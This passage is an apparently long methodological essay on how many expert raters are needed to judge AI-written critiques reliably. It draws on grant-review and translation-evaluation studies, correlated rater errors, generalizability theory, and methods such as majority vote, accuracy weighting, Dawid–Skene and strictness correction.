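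The formula applies to averages, such as the share of raters who vote "correct" on a claim. With eleven raters, that share (8 out of 11, for example) is reliable. Reducing it to a majority verdict discards information, and Wong and Paritosh know of no coefficient that gives the reliability of majority votes.

The most common problem is that nobody knows ρ exactly. For one oncologist rating the oesophageal answers, the 95% interval for ρ runs from 0.222 to 0.436. Reaching a reliability of 0.8 would take six oncologists if ρ is at the upper end of that interval and about 14 if it is at the lower end.

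In a more extreme case, Haider and colleagues' three physicians also judged whether each of 250 answers was right, and agreed unanimously on 245. Kappa was 0.609, but its interval ran from 0.182 to 0.860 because there were so few disagreements and so few wrong answers. With those limits used in place of ρ, the number of raters needed ranges from one to 18.

Pilot studies are usually smaller still. If two raters score 30 critiques and get an ICC of 0.30, a standard 95% interval runs from just below zero to about 0.59. Three raters might then be enough, or no number might be. Even with 300 critiques, the interval would be about 0.19 to 0.40, which means each score would need between 6 and 17 raters.

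Kim and colleagues' 908 claims came from only 27 papers, and the same two scientists rated all the claims about a given paper. If one pair disagreed a great deal, that would affect dozens of claims. The figures of 11 and 9 are therefore best read as around ten, possibly half or twice that. An organiser who has to be sure of reaching 0.8 should plan from the lower end of the interval for ρ.

### Evidence from grant review

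*How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations* (Forscher, Cox and colleagues, 2019) is the most direct attempt to count the experts needed for a difficult judgement. It used an experiment in which 412 scientists reviewed 48 proposals for the R01, the main research grant of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Each scientist scored three proposals from 1 to 9, so each proposal had about 26 reviewers. The NIH typically uses about three.

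For overall impact, the score that counts most towards funding, three reviewers gave a reliability of only 0.2. It took 12 to reach 0.5, which the researchers considered a reasonable minimum. By the Spearman–Brown formula, one reviewer's reliability was about 0.08, and a reliability of 0.8 would take 48 reviewers.

The significance of a proposal was even harder to judge. It took 17 reviewers to reach 0.5 if the scores only had to rank the proposals in the same order, and 21 if the scores themselves had to match. The researchers also counted types of words in the written comments, such as praise and negations. The wording depended more on the reviewer than on the proposal, and the researchers estimated that these counts would need at least 86 reviewers to reach 0.5.

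These numbers probably exaggerate the problem. All 48 proposals eventually won funding, half of them at the first attempt, so the sample contained few really bad ones. Reliability is lower when the items being rated are similar in quality, whether they are proposals or critiques.

Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) examined this effect in data from the NIH and the American Institute of Biological Sciences in *When zero may not be zero*. Reliability was above 0.6 when they included the full range of proposals, but often fell to zero when they kept only the best. They were responding to Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), who had concluded that grant review outcomes seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the proposal.

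Reviewers may be good at separating strong proposals from weak ones but nearly useless at ranking the strong ones, which funders often have to do. A hospital that wants to pick the best of several good critiques faces the same problem.

Pier and colleagues also found that reviewers disagreed on how to turn a given number of strengths and weaknesses into a score. This disagreement is a reason to define the scale more clearly before adding reviewers.

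Real NIH panels discuss a proposal after the first scores, but the experiment left this stage out. Forscher and colleagues think that discussion may improve reliability. It would tend to bring the scores closer together, but that is an improvement only if the reviewers converge on the right answer rather than on the most confident reviewer's opinion.

### When raters make the same errors

The calculations so far assume that raters err independently. Experts with the same training often don't, because they have read the same textbooks and may have the same gaps in their knowledge.

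Suppose that the errors of any two raters correlate at r, so that when one scores a critique too high, the others tend to as well. The variance of the average error is then no longer E/k. It also includes a contribution from every pair of raters:

variance of the average error = (E/k) × (1 + (k − 1)r)

A panel of only k / (1 + (k − 1)r) independent raters would have an average error this small. This number is the *effective number of raters*. It approaches 1/r as the actual panel grows, but never exceeds it.

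| Raters on the panel | Worth if r = 0.1 | Worth if r = 0.2 | Worth if r = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 6.9 | 4.2 | 2.3 |
| No limit | 10 | 5 | 2.5 |

With r = 0.2, five raters are worth 2.8 independent ones, and going from ten to twenty adds only 0.6.

In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed that sources with related errors, such as experts who forecast the same quantity, are together worth a smaller number of independent ones. They also found that the value of each further source can fall very quickly. Because this result surprised other researchers, *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (1991) set out to explain the intuition behind it.

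The errors that raters share are hard to detect because they make the raters agree. Suppose that quality has a variance of 1, one rater's errors have a variance of 2, and r is 0.2. Any two raters then have in common both the true quality and a shared error with a variance of 0.4. A study that looks only at how well raters agree will count the shared error as quality:

| Raters | Reliability the study would measure | Share of variation really due to quality |
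|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.71 |

With five raters, the study's measured reliability would be 0.81, which would seem high enough, although only 58% of the variation in the average scores came from quality. Adding raters would move the measured reliability towards 1, but the share of variation that came from quality could not exceed 71%. This also limits what the word-pair experiment proves, since an error shared by all online workers would have appeared in both sets of ratings and looked like agreement.

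Raters in the NeurIPS experiment shared an error when they gave padded reviews higher scores. Raters can also share an error that is the same for every critique. If they all score one point too high, the ranking is unaffected and no reliability coefficient will reveal the problem, but critiques that deserve a 4 will pass a threshold of 5. Stanford AIMS Lab compares this to a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high.

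Forscher and colleagues suspected something similar in their own data. Their reviewers agreed most when judging the investigator, and three reviewers reached a reliability of 0.35 for ranking on that criterion. The researchers suggest that reviewers may simply have counted past grants and publications. Everyone can count these in the same way, so the scores would agree whether or not the counts are a good measure of the scientist.

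To find errors that raters share, a study must compare their ratings with something other than similar ratings, such as reference errors. Suppose organisers plant a drug interaction in a discharge letter and a critique misses it. If most of the panel still gives that critique a high completeness score, the panel has a shared gap in its knowledge, however closely its members agree.

Choosing raters who are likely to make different errors reduces the errors they share. For the discharge letter, adding one pharmacist would help more than adding twenty doctors who all overlook the same drug interaction.

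Raters from outside the specialty may make larger individual errors, but their average can still be more accurate if those errors are unrelated. For example, if three raters from different professions have unrelated errors, each with a variance 1.5 times that of a specialist's, their average is slightly more accurate than that of five specialists whose errors correlate at 0.4.

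## How to divide expert time when comparing critics

A hospital choosing between two critics needs a reliable estimate of the difference between their average scores. It doesn't need a reliable score for every critique, so putting ten raters on each one would be a poor use of their time. The hospital could use the same hours to cover more documents, or divide them among more raters who each rate fewer critiques.

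*Generalizability theory*, a framework from educational testing, helps researchers decide how to divide expert time. As Brennan (1992) explains in *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory*, older test theory puts all error into one random term. With generalizability theory, researchers estimate how much each source of error contributes, then use the estimates to design an efficient study.

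### Where the variation in scores comes from

If several critics write critiques of the same documents and every rater scores all of them, the variation in scores has seven components:

| Component | Example |
|---|---|
| Critic | One critic is better on average |
| Document | Critiques of some letters score higher, whoever wrote and rated them |
| Rater | The pharmacist is stricter than the physician |
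| Critic × document | One critic does unusually well on letters with drug interactions |
| Critic × rater | The pharmacist favours the critic that checks doses |
| Document × rater | The physician is harsh about all critiques of pneumonia letters |
| Residual | Everything else, including slips |

The critic × document interaction also includes chance differences between runs. Stanford AIMS Lab points out that an AI system can give different outputs each time it runs the same prompt. If a critic writes only one critique per letter, there is no way to tell a lucky or unlucky run from a strength or weakness on that letter.

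When the same raters judge every critic on the same documents, the document, rater and document × rater components cancel, as in any side-by-side comparison. The error that remains in a critic's mean score has this variance:

σ²(critic×document) / documents + σ²(critic×rater) / raters + σ²(residual) / (documents × raters)

Brennan gives an example in which students write essays and raters mark them. The students correspond to critics and the essay topics to documents. The variances are 0.15 for student × topic, 0.04 for student × rater and 0.12 for the residual. With three topics and two raters, the error variance is 0.15/3 + 0.04/2 + 0.12/6 = 0.09. The students' true averages have a variance of 0.25, so the reliability of their mean scores is 0.25 / 0.34, or 0.74. Since the topics cause far more error than the raters, Brennan advises using as many topics as possible and probably no more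 than three raters.

That advice depends on the numbers in the example and assumes that the scores only have to rank the students. For an absolute judgement, such as whether a critic's average is above 5, strictness and difficulty also count as error. In Brennan's example, this raises the error variance from 0.09 to 0.12.

### Several ways to use 120 ratings

In this invented example, experts score two critics from 1 to 7, and the hospital can collect up to 120 ratings per critic. The variances are 0.20 for critic × document, 0.05 for critic × rater and 0.75 for the residual.

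| Design | Critic × document | Critic × rater | Residual | Error variance of a critic's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 letters, the same four raters on each | 0.00667 | 0.01250 | 0.00625 | 0.0254 |
| 120 letters shared among four raters | 0.00167 | 0.01250 | 0.00625 | 0.0204 |
| 120 letters shared among twelve raters | 0.00167 | 0.00417 | 0.00625 | 0.0121 |

The residual contributes the same amount to the error in every design because each has 120 ratings per critic. Using 120 letters instead of 30 reduces the error by a fifth. Dividing those letters among twelve raters instead of four reduces it by a further two fifths, even though each letter still has only one rater.

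Describing a study by its number of raters per document is therefore misleading. The first design has four raters per letter and the third has only one, but the third uses twelve raters in total and the first uses four. If one rater favours a particular critic, that preference makes up a quarter of the result in the first design and a twelfth in the third.

The difference between two critics' means has twice the error variance of one mean, so its standard error is 0.23 points in the first design and 0.16 in the third. A true difference of 0.4 points would be less than two standard errors in the first design and about two and a half in the third.

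When each rater has different letters, the hospital can analyse the comparison without knowing any of the components. It calculates the average difference between the two critics for each rater and treats that average as one observation. With only four raters, it is hard to judge how much raters vary. Allowing for that, the 95% margin of error would typically be about 0.34 points with twelve raters and 0.64 with four.

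All this depends on each rater judging both critics, so that differences in strictness cancel. If each critic instead had its own panel of four, and strictness had a variance of 0.30, strictness would add 0.30 / 4 = 0.075 to the error variance of each mean, about three times the entire error variance in the first design.

None of these designs removes a preference that all raters share, such as one for longer critiques.

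### What reading and training cost

A rater has to read a document before judging any critique of it, but using fewer documents doesn't reduce the total reading if each one gets proportionally more raters. Thirty letters with four raters each take 120 readings, the same as 120 letters with one rater each.

Having different raters judge the two critics wastes reading time. Suppose a research paper takes three hours to read and each critique takes half an hour to judge. One rater who judges both critiques needs four hours, while two raters who judge one each need seven hours in total. With 480 hours, the first arrangement covers 120 papers and the second covers 68. Once a rater has read the paper, judging a third critic adds only half an hour, so it makes sense to compare several critics in the same study, at least until the raters tire.

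Preparing documents can also be expensive, particularly if organisers plant reference errors and describe them. In that case a second rater may be worth more than another document. For a large pool of raters, a standard result from survey sampling gives the best number per document:

raters per document = √( (σ²(residual) / σ²(critic×document)) × (cost of preparing a document / cost of one rater's work on it) )

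With the invented variances, the first ratio is 0.75 / 0.20 = 3.75. If preparing a document takes as long as one rater's work on it, the best number of raters per document is √3.75, or about two. If preparation takes four times as long, the best number is about four. One rater is best if preparation takes less than roughly half as long as one rater's work.

New raters need training, which is a reason not to keep adding them. Suppose a letter takes ten minutes to read and each of its two critiques takes five minutes to judge, so that 120 letters take 40 hours. If training takes three hours per person, four raters need 52 hours and twelve need 76. The four could use the 24 hours saved on training to judge 72 more letters, but this would lower their error variance only from 0.0204 to 0.0175. Even with unlimited letters, their error variance could not fall below 0.05 / 4 = 0.0125, which is still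 higher than the twelve raters' 0.0121.

With 76 hours of expert time, the best panel has about ten raters, but panels of eight to thirteen are nearly as good, so an organiser can choose a sensible size without knowing the variances precisely.

### Evidence from professional translators

The arithmetic above uses invented variances. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) tested similar choices on real ratings of machine translation. Professional translators marked errors in translations of 181 documents by 15 systems for German and 13 for Chinese. A fixed rule turned the type and severity of each error into a score. For each document, the same three translators, from a pool of seven for German and six for Chinese, marked every system's version. In total, the translators produced nearly 140,000 ratings of short segments,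 usually one sentence each.

The researchers drew many smaller studies from these ratings and checked whether one study's results held in another. They counted a second study as confirming the first only if every statistically significant difference between systems in the first pointed the same way in the second.

For a fixed number of ratings, studies with one translator per document were consistently more stable than studies with two translators and half as many documents. This fits the formula, since halving the number of documents doubles the critic × document error and leaves the rest unchanged. The researchers chose new documents for each simulated study in this test, so differences between documents counted as error. This is the right choice when a hospital wants results that apply to next year's letters.

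Having the same translator rate all systems' versions of a document improved stability greatly. For German, it roughly doubled stability compared with assigning translations at random. Giving each translator equal numbers of translations from every system, but from different documents, generally helped less. This cancels out a translator's general strictness, but not strictness about particular documents, such as those in a field where the translator has firm views on style.

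The results conflict on whether to share the work evenly. Even sharing made the German studies more stable but the Chinese ones less so. Riley and colleagues trace this to how their translators disagreed, which they measured with a rank correlation that is 1 when two people put the systems in the same order:

| Average correlation between two translators' rankings | German | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
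| On single documents | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Over all the documents they shared | 0.69 | 0.85 |

The Chinese translators disagreed more about individual documents but agreed closely about which systems were better overall. In the terms used above, their residual was large and their critic × rater variance was small, so there was little of that variance for more translators to average out.

This explains why sharing the work did not help much, but not why it did harm. Riley and colleagues think that each translator saw too little of the data for the noise to cancel out. The design may also have made uneven sharing look better than it is. The Chinese documents were in two groups with three translators each, so if one translator does all of each group, only nine different studies are possible, and some of the repeats would be nearly identical.

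I would not apply the exact findings to critiques, because marking errors in a translation is a better-defined task than rating usefulness, and no document had more than three raters. A stable ranking can also be wrong, as Riley and colleagues acknowledge. But the preference for more documents follows from the arithmetic of averages, so it should hold for critics too, unless documents take a lot of time or money to prepare.

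### Why other studies recommend more than ten raters

Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* They simulated ratings based on seven real datasets, including tweets that people had rated for offensiveness, and compared two imaginary AI models that predict such ratings. Model A's answers followed the same pattern as people's, while model B's had a small error added. The researchers wanted to know how much data it takes to detect that A is better.

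On the study's main measure, five to ten responses per item were not enough. With 1,000 items, it took at least 25 responses per item. For a fixed total number of responses, collecting more responses on each of fewer items gave stronger evidence, in some cases up to 100 responses per item.

The disagreement with Riley and colleagues comes mostly from differences in what the studies measure. Homan and colleagues' main measure is the distance between a model's average answer to an item and people's average rating of it. A distance is never negative, so errors don't cancel across items.

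A small invented case shows the effect. Suppose that people's ratings of a comment and both models' answers all vary with a standard deviation of 1. Model A is right on average and model B is half a point too high. The expected distances are then:

| Responses per comment, from people and from each model | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.13 | 1.20 |
| 25 | 0.23 | 0.51 |

With one response, both distances are mostly noise, and adding comments only gives a more precise estimate of that noise. With 25 responses, the difference between the models is four times as large. A critic's mean score doesn't have this problem, because ratings that are too high on some documents offset ratings that are too low on others.

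Homan and colleagues found that the best balance between items and responses per item depended on the measure. When they counted the items on which each model came closer to people's ratings, more items and fewer responses per item worked better. Critiques are complex outputs, and they note that such outputs have no set of human answers to compare with, so a study would have to compare the ratings each model's outputs receive.

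Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, extended the simulations to labels such as "toxic" and "not toxic". In every dataset, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough on at least one measure, almost always with more than ten raters per item. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, recommend rating more items for comparisons with the majority vote and using more raters per item to capture the range of opinion.

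### When the same raters judge many items

These simulations treat every rating as if it came from a new person, but in practice the same raters judge many items and bring the same preferences to each. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) corrected this in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* by resampling real ratings and tracking who gave each one.

One of their datasets has 350 chatbot conversations, each rated for safety by all 123 raters. The researchers compared two simulated models with the majority vote, using 5,000 ratings. The p-value, the probability of a difference this large if the models were equally good, was 0.019 when they ignored who gave each rating and 0.045 when they kept track. In a dataset of social media comments, where the same people had rated batches of 20, keeping track of who gave each rating raised the number of ratings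 needed from 500 to 2,500.

The hospital would make the same mistake if it treated its 120 ratings per critic as independent. It would calculate an error variance of 1.00 / 120 = 0.0083, about a third of the true figure for four raters on 30 letters.

Pandita and colleagues recommend considering more raters per item. For comparing critics' averages, I think this is better read as a case for more different raters in the study. When every rater judges every conversation, the number of raters per conversation equals the number in the study, so the results can't separate their effects. A study of critics gets much of the benefit by spreading documents across many raters, without collecting ten ratings of each document.

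### Averages, majorities and the spread of opinion

Estimating the share of claims that a majority of experts would accept takes more raters per claim than estimating the average acceptance rate. Suppose that 60% of experts would accept each of a critic's claims. One rater per claim is enough to estimate the average correctly, at about 60%. The share of claims that a majority would accept is 100%, but however many claims are rated, one rater per claim would put it at about 60%, panels of three at about 65% and panels of 25 at about 85%.

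This may be why the advice to use more items for majority votes doesn't always hold. In Pandita and colleagues' 2026 results, the best number of raters per item for majority votes was one for the social media comments, 40 for the chatbot conversations and 100 for a set of texts that people from 21 countries had rated for offensiveness. The figure for the comments is doubtful because each comment had only five raters to resample, and the conversation data behaved in much the same way when the researchers cut it down to five raters.

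Disagreement among raters can matter as well as their average rating. Two critics might both average 4, one because every rater gives it a 4 and the other because half give it a 2 and half a 6. A hospital might well prefer the first. With one rater per letter, the hospital can't tell whether the second critic's ratings vary because raters disagree or because it does better on some letters than others. Two raters on each of many letters would show how much raters disagree on average. Finding out *which* critiques divide experts takes many raters per critique, and for that purpose the advice to use more than ten is reasonable.

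### How many documents need two raters

Giving each letter one rater is efficient for comparing critics, but it leaves the reliability of single scores unknown. Brennan (2022) notes that when a study has only one condition of some kind, such as one rater, at least two effects can't be separated. In the invented case, the critic × document variance of 0.20 and the residual of 0.75 would appear only as a combined 0.95. This doesn't affect the comparison of critics, because both variances are divided by 120, but nobody could tell whether a critique that scored 3 was poor or had an unsympathetic rater.

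The usual solution is to give some of the documents a second rater. With two raters, the standard error of the ICC for one rater is approximately (1 − ICC²) / √(n − 1), where n is the number of critiques that both have scored. For a 95% margin of error of a given size, the study needs about this many:

| True ICC for one rater | Margin of ±0.2 | Margin of ±0.15 | Margin of ±0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
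| 0.3 | 80 | 140 | 320 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 100 | 220 |
| 0.7 | 25 | 45 | 100 |

A subset of 20 or 30 critiques is nearly useless unless the raters are very reliable. Showing that the ICC is above zero takes about 37 critiques if its true value is 0.3, and about 380 if it is 0.1.

The number of documents is a safer measure of how much evidence there is than the number of critiques. A rater who misreads a letter may misjudge every critique of it, so ten critiques of one letter are weaker evidence than one critique of each of ten letters. For the same reason, it is safer to count papers than claims, as with the 27 doubly rated papers in Kim and colleagues' study.

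Collecting second ratings makes the comparison only slightly less precise. If the twelve raters gave every letter two ratings, they would have time for 60 letters instead of 120, and the error variance would rise from 0.0121 to 0.0138. That increase would be worth accepting for a hospital that also wants to know how far to trust single scores. The increase would be larger if critics varied more from letter to letter.

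Organisers should also vary which raters share documents. Riley and colleagues did this for German by rotating the translators through seven groups of documents, so that each translator shared documents with several others. Their two groups of Chinese documents had no translators in common, which makes it hard to tell whether low scores in one group come from a strict trio or from poor translations. Uneven overlap leaves gaps in the data, and Smith and Kline (2025) warn in *Unbalanced and Missing Data Generalizability Analyses* that gaps make the calculations much less straightforward, so it helps to settle the method of analysis before rating starts.

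Organisers should choose at random which documents get a second rating. If they ask for one only when the first rater seems unsure, these documents will be mostly hard cases, and the raters will look less reliable than they are.

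## How to combine the ratings

The way a study combines its ratings can decide which critiques people use. Suppose that five raters score four critiques from 1 to 7, and the hospital uses only critiques that score at least 5:

| | Physician | Family doctor | Geriatrician | Nurse | Pharmacist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critique E | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Critique F | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Critique G | 4 | 7 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
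| Critique H | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The pharmacist gave E a 1 because it misses a dangerous drug interaction, which none of the other raters noticed. Five simple methods give the results below. The trimmed mean is the average without the highest and lowest scores.

| | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean | Did a majority give at least 5? | Did all give at least 5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critique E | 4.6 | 5 | 5.3 | yes | no |
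| Critique F | 4.6 | 5 | 4.7 | yes | no |
| Critique G | 5.2 | 4 | 5.0 | no | no |
| Critique H | 5.0 | 5 | 5.0 | yes | yes |

Only H passes under every method. G also passes under the mean, E and G under the trimmed mean, and E and F under the median. Majority vote always gives the same result as the median here, because the median of five scores is at least 5 exactly when three or more raters gave at least 5.

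### Mean, median and trimmed mean

The *mean* uses the exact value of every score. Taking the mean assumes that errors in opposite directions cancel, and that the step from 1 to 2 is worth as much as the step from 5 to 6. But one rater can move the mean of five scores by up to 1.2 points, so a single mistake can decide the result.

The *median* and the *trimmed mean* limit the influence of any one rater. That helps if somebody has misread the scale, but both methods discard an extreme score whatever the reason for it. With critique E, they discard the score of the only rater who noticed the missing interaction. They are also less precise than the mean when nobody has made such a mistake. If errors follow a bell curve, the median of five raters is about as precise as the mean of 3.5 raters, and the trimmed mean of five is about as precise as the mean of 4.4.

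The mean is usually the better choice for comparing critics over many documents, because precision matters there. For a decision about one critique, asking the pharmacist why she gave a 1 makes more sense than picking a formula that hides her rating.

### Majority vote and unanimity

Majority vote suits yes-or-no questions, such as whether a claim is correct. If each rater is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority of three is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

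0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

If raters are independent and each is right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78.4% of the time, a majority of five 83.7% and a majority of nine 90.1%. Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024) note in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* that majority voting implicitly assumes raters are independent and equally reliable. Raters must also be right more than half the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, a majority of five is right 32% of the time, which is worse than one rater alone.

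A panel's raters can be accurate on average and still be right less than 50% of the time on certain claims, such as those about drug interactions that most doctors don't know. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that adding raters to the vote never fixes this. If shared gaps in training make raters more likely to be wrong than right on 10% of claims, even an unlimited panel will get about 10% of its verdicts wrong.

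*Unanimity* is a much stricter rule, and it becomes stricter as the panel grows. If each rater is right 70% of the time, a panel of three unanimously approves a correct claim 34% of the time, and a panel of five does so 17% of the time. For a false claim, the figures are 2.7% and 0.2%. The rule is reasonable when acting on a false claim could harm a patient, but adding raters under this rule also raises the study's standard for accepting a claim.

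Unanimous verdicts are less trustworthy when raters tend to make the same errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine AI models judge how pairs of sentences relate. Their unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, but would have been right 99.99% of the time if the models' errors had been independent.

### Weighting raters by their accuracy

If the organisers know how accurate each rater is, they can do better than count votes equally. A rater who is right 90% of the time is right nine times for every error, so her vote multiplies the odds in favour of her answer by 9. A rater who is right 60% of the time multiplies them by 1.5. Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms, so the best weight for each vote is

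weight = ln(accuracy / (1 − accuracy))

The rater who is right 90% of the time has a weight of ln 9, or 2.20, and each rater who is right 60% of the time has a weight of ln 1.5, or 0.41. Two 60% raters have a combined weight of only 0.81, so if they both disagree with her, the odds are still 9 to 2.25, or 4 to 1, that she is right. It would take six such raters to outvote her. A plain majority vote of the three is right 79% of the time, which is worse than asking her alone.

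How much to trust a rating also depends on the proportion of claims that are correct. Raters in Kim and colleagues' study called 89% of claims correct, or about 8 correct claims for every incorrect one. If that is the true proportion, and a rater who is 90% accurate on both correct and incorrect claims rejects one, the odds that she is right are only 9 to 8. Even a very good expert's rejection of a claim from a strong critic therefore needs a second opinion.

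Reference errors are one way to measure raters' accuracy, but a short test gives poor weights. A rater whose true accuracy is 90% has a 12% chance of getting all 20 claims right in a 20-claim test. If she does, the formula would give her infinite weight. A common fix is to add one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to every rater's results, which would lower her weight to 3.0.

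### The Dawid–Skene method

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate raters' error rates without knowing any of the right answers. Dawid and Skene developed the method with errors in patient records in mind.

Suppose that a pharmacist and two doctors judge whether each of 100 claims is correct. The pharmacist is right 90% of the time and each doctor 70%, but the organisers don't know this. If errors are independent, the expected pattern of votes is:

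| Who disagrees with the other two | Claims |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 45 |
| The pharmacist | 13 |
| The first doctor | 21 |
| The second doctor | 21 |

The method then works like this:

1. Estimate the labels. Majority vote is a convenient start.
2. Estimate each rater's error rates by comparing the ratings with those labels. The pharmacist matches 87 labels and each doctor 79.
3. Estimate the labels again, giving each rater the weight that these error rates imply. When the pharmacist disagrees with both doctors, the odds for her are 87/13, or 6.7, and the odds for them are (79/21)², or 14.2. The chance that she is right is 6.7 / (6.7 + 14.2), or 32%.
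4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing, counting each uncertain label as a probability.

In later rounds, the chance that the pharmacist is right rises to 41% and then 45%. It passes 50% in the seventh round and settles at 62%. At that point, the estimated accuracies are 90% for her and 70% for the doctors. Although the method starts from the majority vote, its final result is her rating rather than the one both doctors gave.

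This works because accurate raters leave a trace in the pattern of agreement. The pharmacist agrees with each doctor on 66 claims, while the doctors agree with each other on only 58. Let each rater's margin be twice their accuracy minus 1, so that guessing gives 0 and perfection gives 1. With independent errors,

2 × agreement − 1 = (first rater's margin) × (second rater's margin)

The two doctors' agreement gives 0.16, so each doctor's margin is √0.16 = 0.4, which means 70% accuracy. The pharmacist's agreement with a doctor gives 0.32, so her margin is 0.32 / 0.4 = 0.8, which means 90% accuracy.

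The example assumes each rater has a single accuracy. The full method estimates separate error rates for each true label, because a rater may recognise correct claims easily and still miss many false ones.

### How much overlap Dawid–Skene needs

With two possible labels, three raters can answer in eight ways, which gives seven independent frequencies. The full method also has seven unknowns, which are two error rates for each rater and the share of claims that are correct. Two raters give only three frequencies for five unknowns, so many sets of error rates fit the data equally well. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) shows that two raters can be enough if the items fall into two groups with different shares of positive labels and each rater's error rates are the same in both groups.

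This condition matters because most of the claims that got a second opinion in Kim and colleagues' study had only two raters. Raters probably don't err equally often on the obvious groups, AI-written and human-written claims, since they agreed much more about the AI-written ones.

Three raters also need to rate many of the same claims. In the example, the doctors could easily have agreed on 63 of the 100 claims instead of 58, and the formula would then put the pharmacist's accuracy at 81%. If they had agreed on 53, the formula would put her accuracy above 100%, which is impossible. With 1,000 shared claims, equally likely chance variation would put the estimate between about 87% and 95%. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) uses pairs of raters because estimating the joint answers of three normally takes a large number of responses.

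A long scale makes the shortage worse because the full method has more error rates to estimate, 42 for each rater on a scale from 1 to 7. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) notes this problem when there are many categories and describes simpler models that give each rater one reliability figure.

With enough data, the gain can be large. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated 12 raters who labelled 1,500 items. Five raters were good, five were mediocre and two were wrong at least half the time.

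| Votes per item | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81.2% right | 88.2% right |
| 5 | 87.3% right | 94.4% right |
| 7 | 91.0% right | 97.0% right |

In the simulation, Dawid–Skene with five votes per item did better than majority vote with seven. But the simulated raters made their errors independently, as Dawid–Skene assumes, and the gain was smaller without the two bad raters. Even with three votes per item, each rater labelled about 375 items, which would take an expert about 31 hours at five minutes per claim.

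The calculation can also go wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that it may stop at a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall, so it is worth running it from several starting points. Hanada and Futami point out that swapping "correct" and "not correct" throughout fits the data just as well, so choosing between the two versions requires an assumption, such as that a particular rater is right more often than wrong.

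### When most raters share an error

Dawid–Skene estimates each rater's reliability from their agreement with the other raters. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* calls this "a popularity contest for labels". If most raters make the same mistake, the method outputs the wrong label.

Suppose the pharmacist and the two doctors judge whether each of 100 critiques missed anything serious. The pharmacist is always right. Both doctors are right about 70 critiques but overlook the same drug interactions in the other 30. The majority vote matches the doctors' answer every time, so in step 2 the doctors appear to be always right and the pharmacist appears to be wrong 30% of the time. Step 3 then changes nothing. The method therefore wrongly ranks the doctors above the pharmacist, and its confidence in that ranking would grow if they rated more critiques of the same kind.

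In Kohli's experiment with AI judges, Dawid–Skene and weighting by accuracy closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. *JABER* (2026) is more cautious about panels that include AI judges. It keeps jointly estimating whether a label is right and whether the raters share a bias, instead of treating agreement as proof. For a panel of experts, a small set of reference errors would be more useful than a better algorithm for combining ratings.

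### Correcting for strictness

The usual correction for strictness is to standardise each rater's scores: subtract the rater's average and divide by the rater's standard deviation. This assumes that all raters scored critiques of about the same quality. Here is what can happen when they didn't:

| | J | K | L | M | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 6 | 6 | 3 | – | – |
| Pharmacist | – | – | 2 | 3 | 1 |

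The physician's average is 5 and the pharmacist's is 2. Standardisation removes this whole gap, as if it came only from the pharmacist being stricter. M then scores 1.00 and comes first, ahead of J and K at 0.58. But their scores for L, the only critique they both rated, suggest that the pharmacist is just one point stricter and that the rest of the gap comes from having rated worse critiques. If so, the physician would give M about a 4, well below J and K.

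Riley and colleagues tested standardisation on their professional translators, who seemed to differ mainly in harshness, with one marking as major an error that another marked as minor. Standardisation made the rankings of translation systems more stable. The gain was often small when the same translator rated every system's version of a document and all translators did equal work, so the researchers recommend standardisation only weakly. The gain was much larger in studies where one of these conditions was not met. They also tried giving more weight to translators who marked more errors, in case these were the more careful ones, but this had a less consistent effect.

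A *mixed-effects model* uses the critiques that raters have in common. It estimates quality and strictness together, from the same sum that Goldberg and colleagues used for conference reviews. It also treats a rater's strictness as uncertain and pulls the estimate towards the average when there is little evidence. If the quality of the critiques were known, the fraction of an apparent difference that the model keeps would be

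n × variance of strictness / (n × variance of strictness + variance of the remainder)

where n is the number of critiques the rater has scored. With the conference variances of 0.43 and 1.47, a rater who scores two points too low on three critiques counts as 0.9 points stricter than average. After 20 critiques with the same gap, the figure is 1.7.

The *many-facet Rasch model*, common in educational testing, does a similar job without assuming that all steps on the scale are equally large:

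ln(chance of score k / chance of score k − 1) = quality − strictness − difficulty of step k

If the physician is equally likely to give a critique a 4 or a 5, a pharmacist who is one unit stricter would give it a 4 about 2.7 times as often as a 5.

Both models need raters who are linked through shared critiques, directly or through other raters. Otherwise the analyst has to assume that separate groups are equally strict or that their critiques are equally good. Both models also usually treat a rater's strictness as constant. If the pharmacist is severe only about drug errors, the models will raise her scores on everything else too. Finally, a low score can mean that a rater has noticed more flaws, and correcting for strictness would then remove the most useful ratings in the study.

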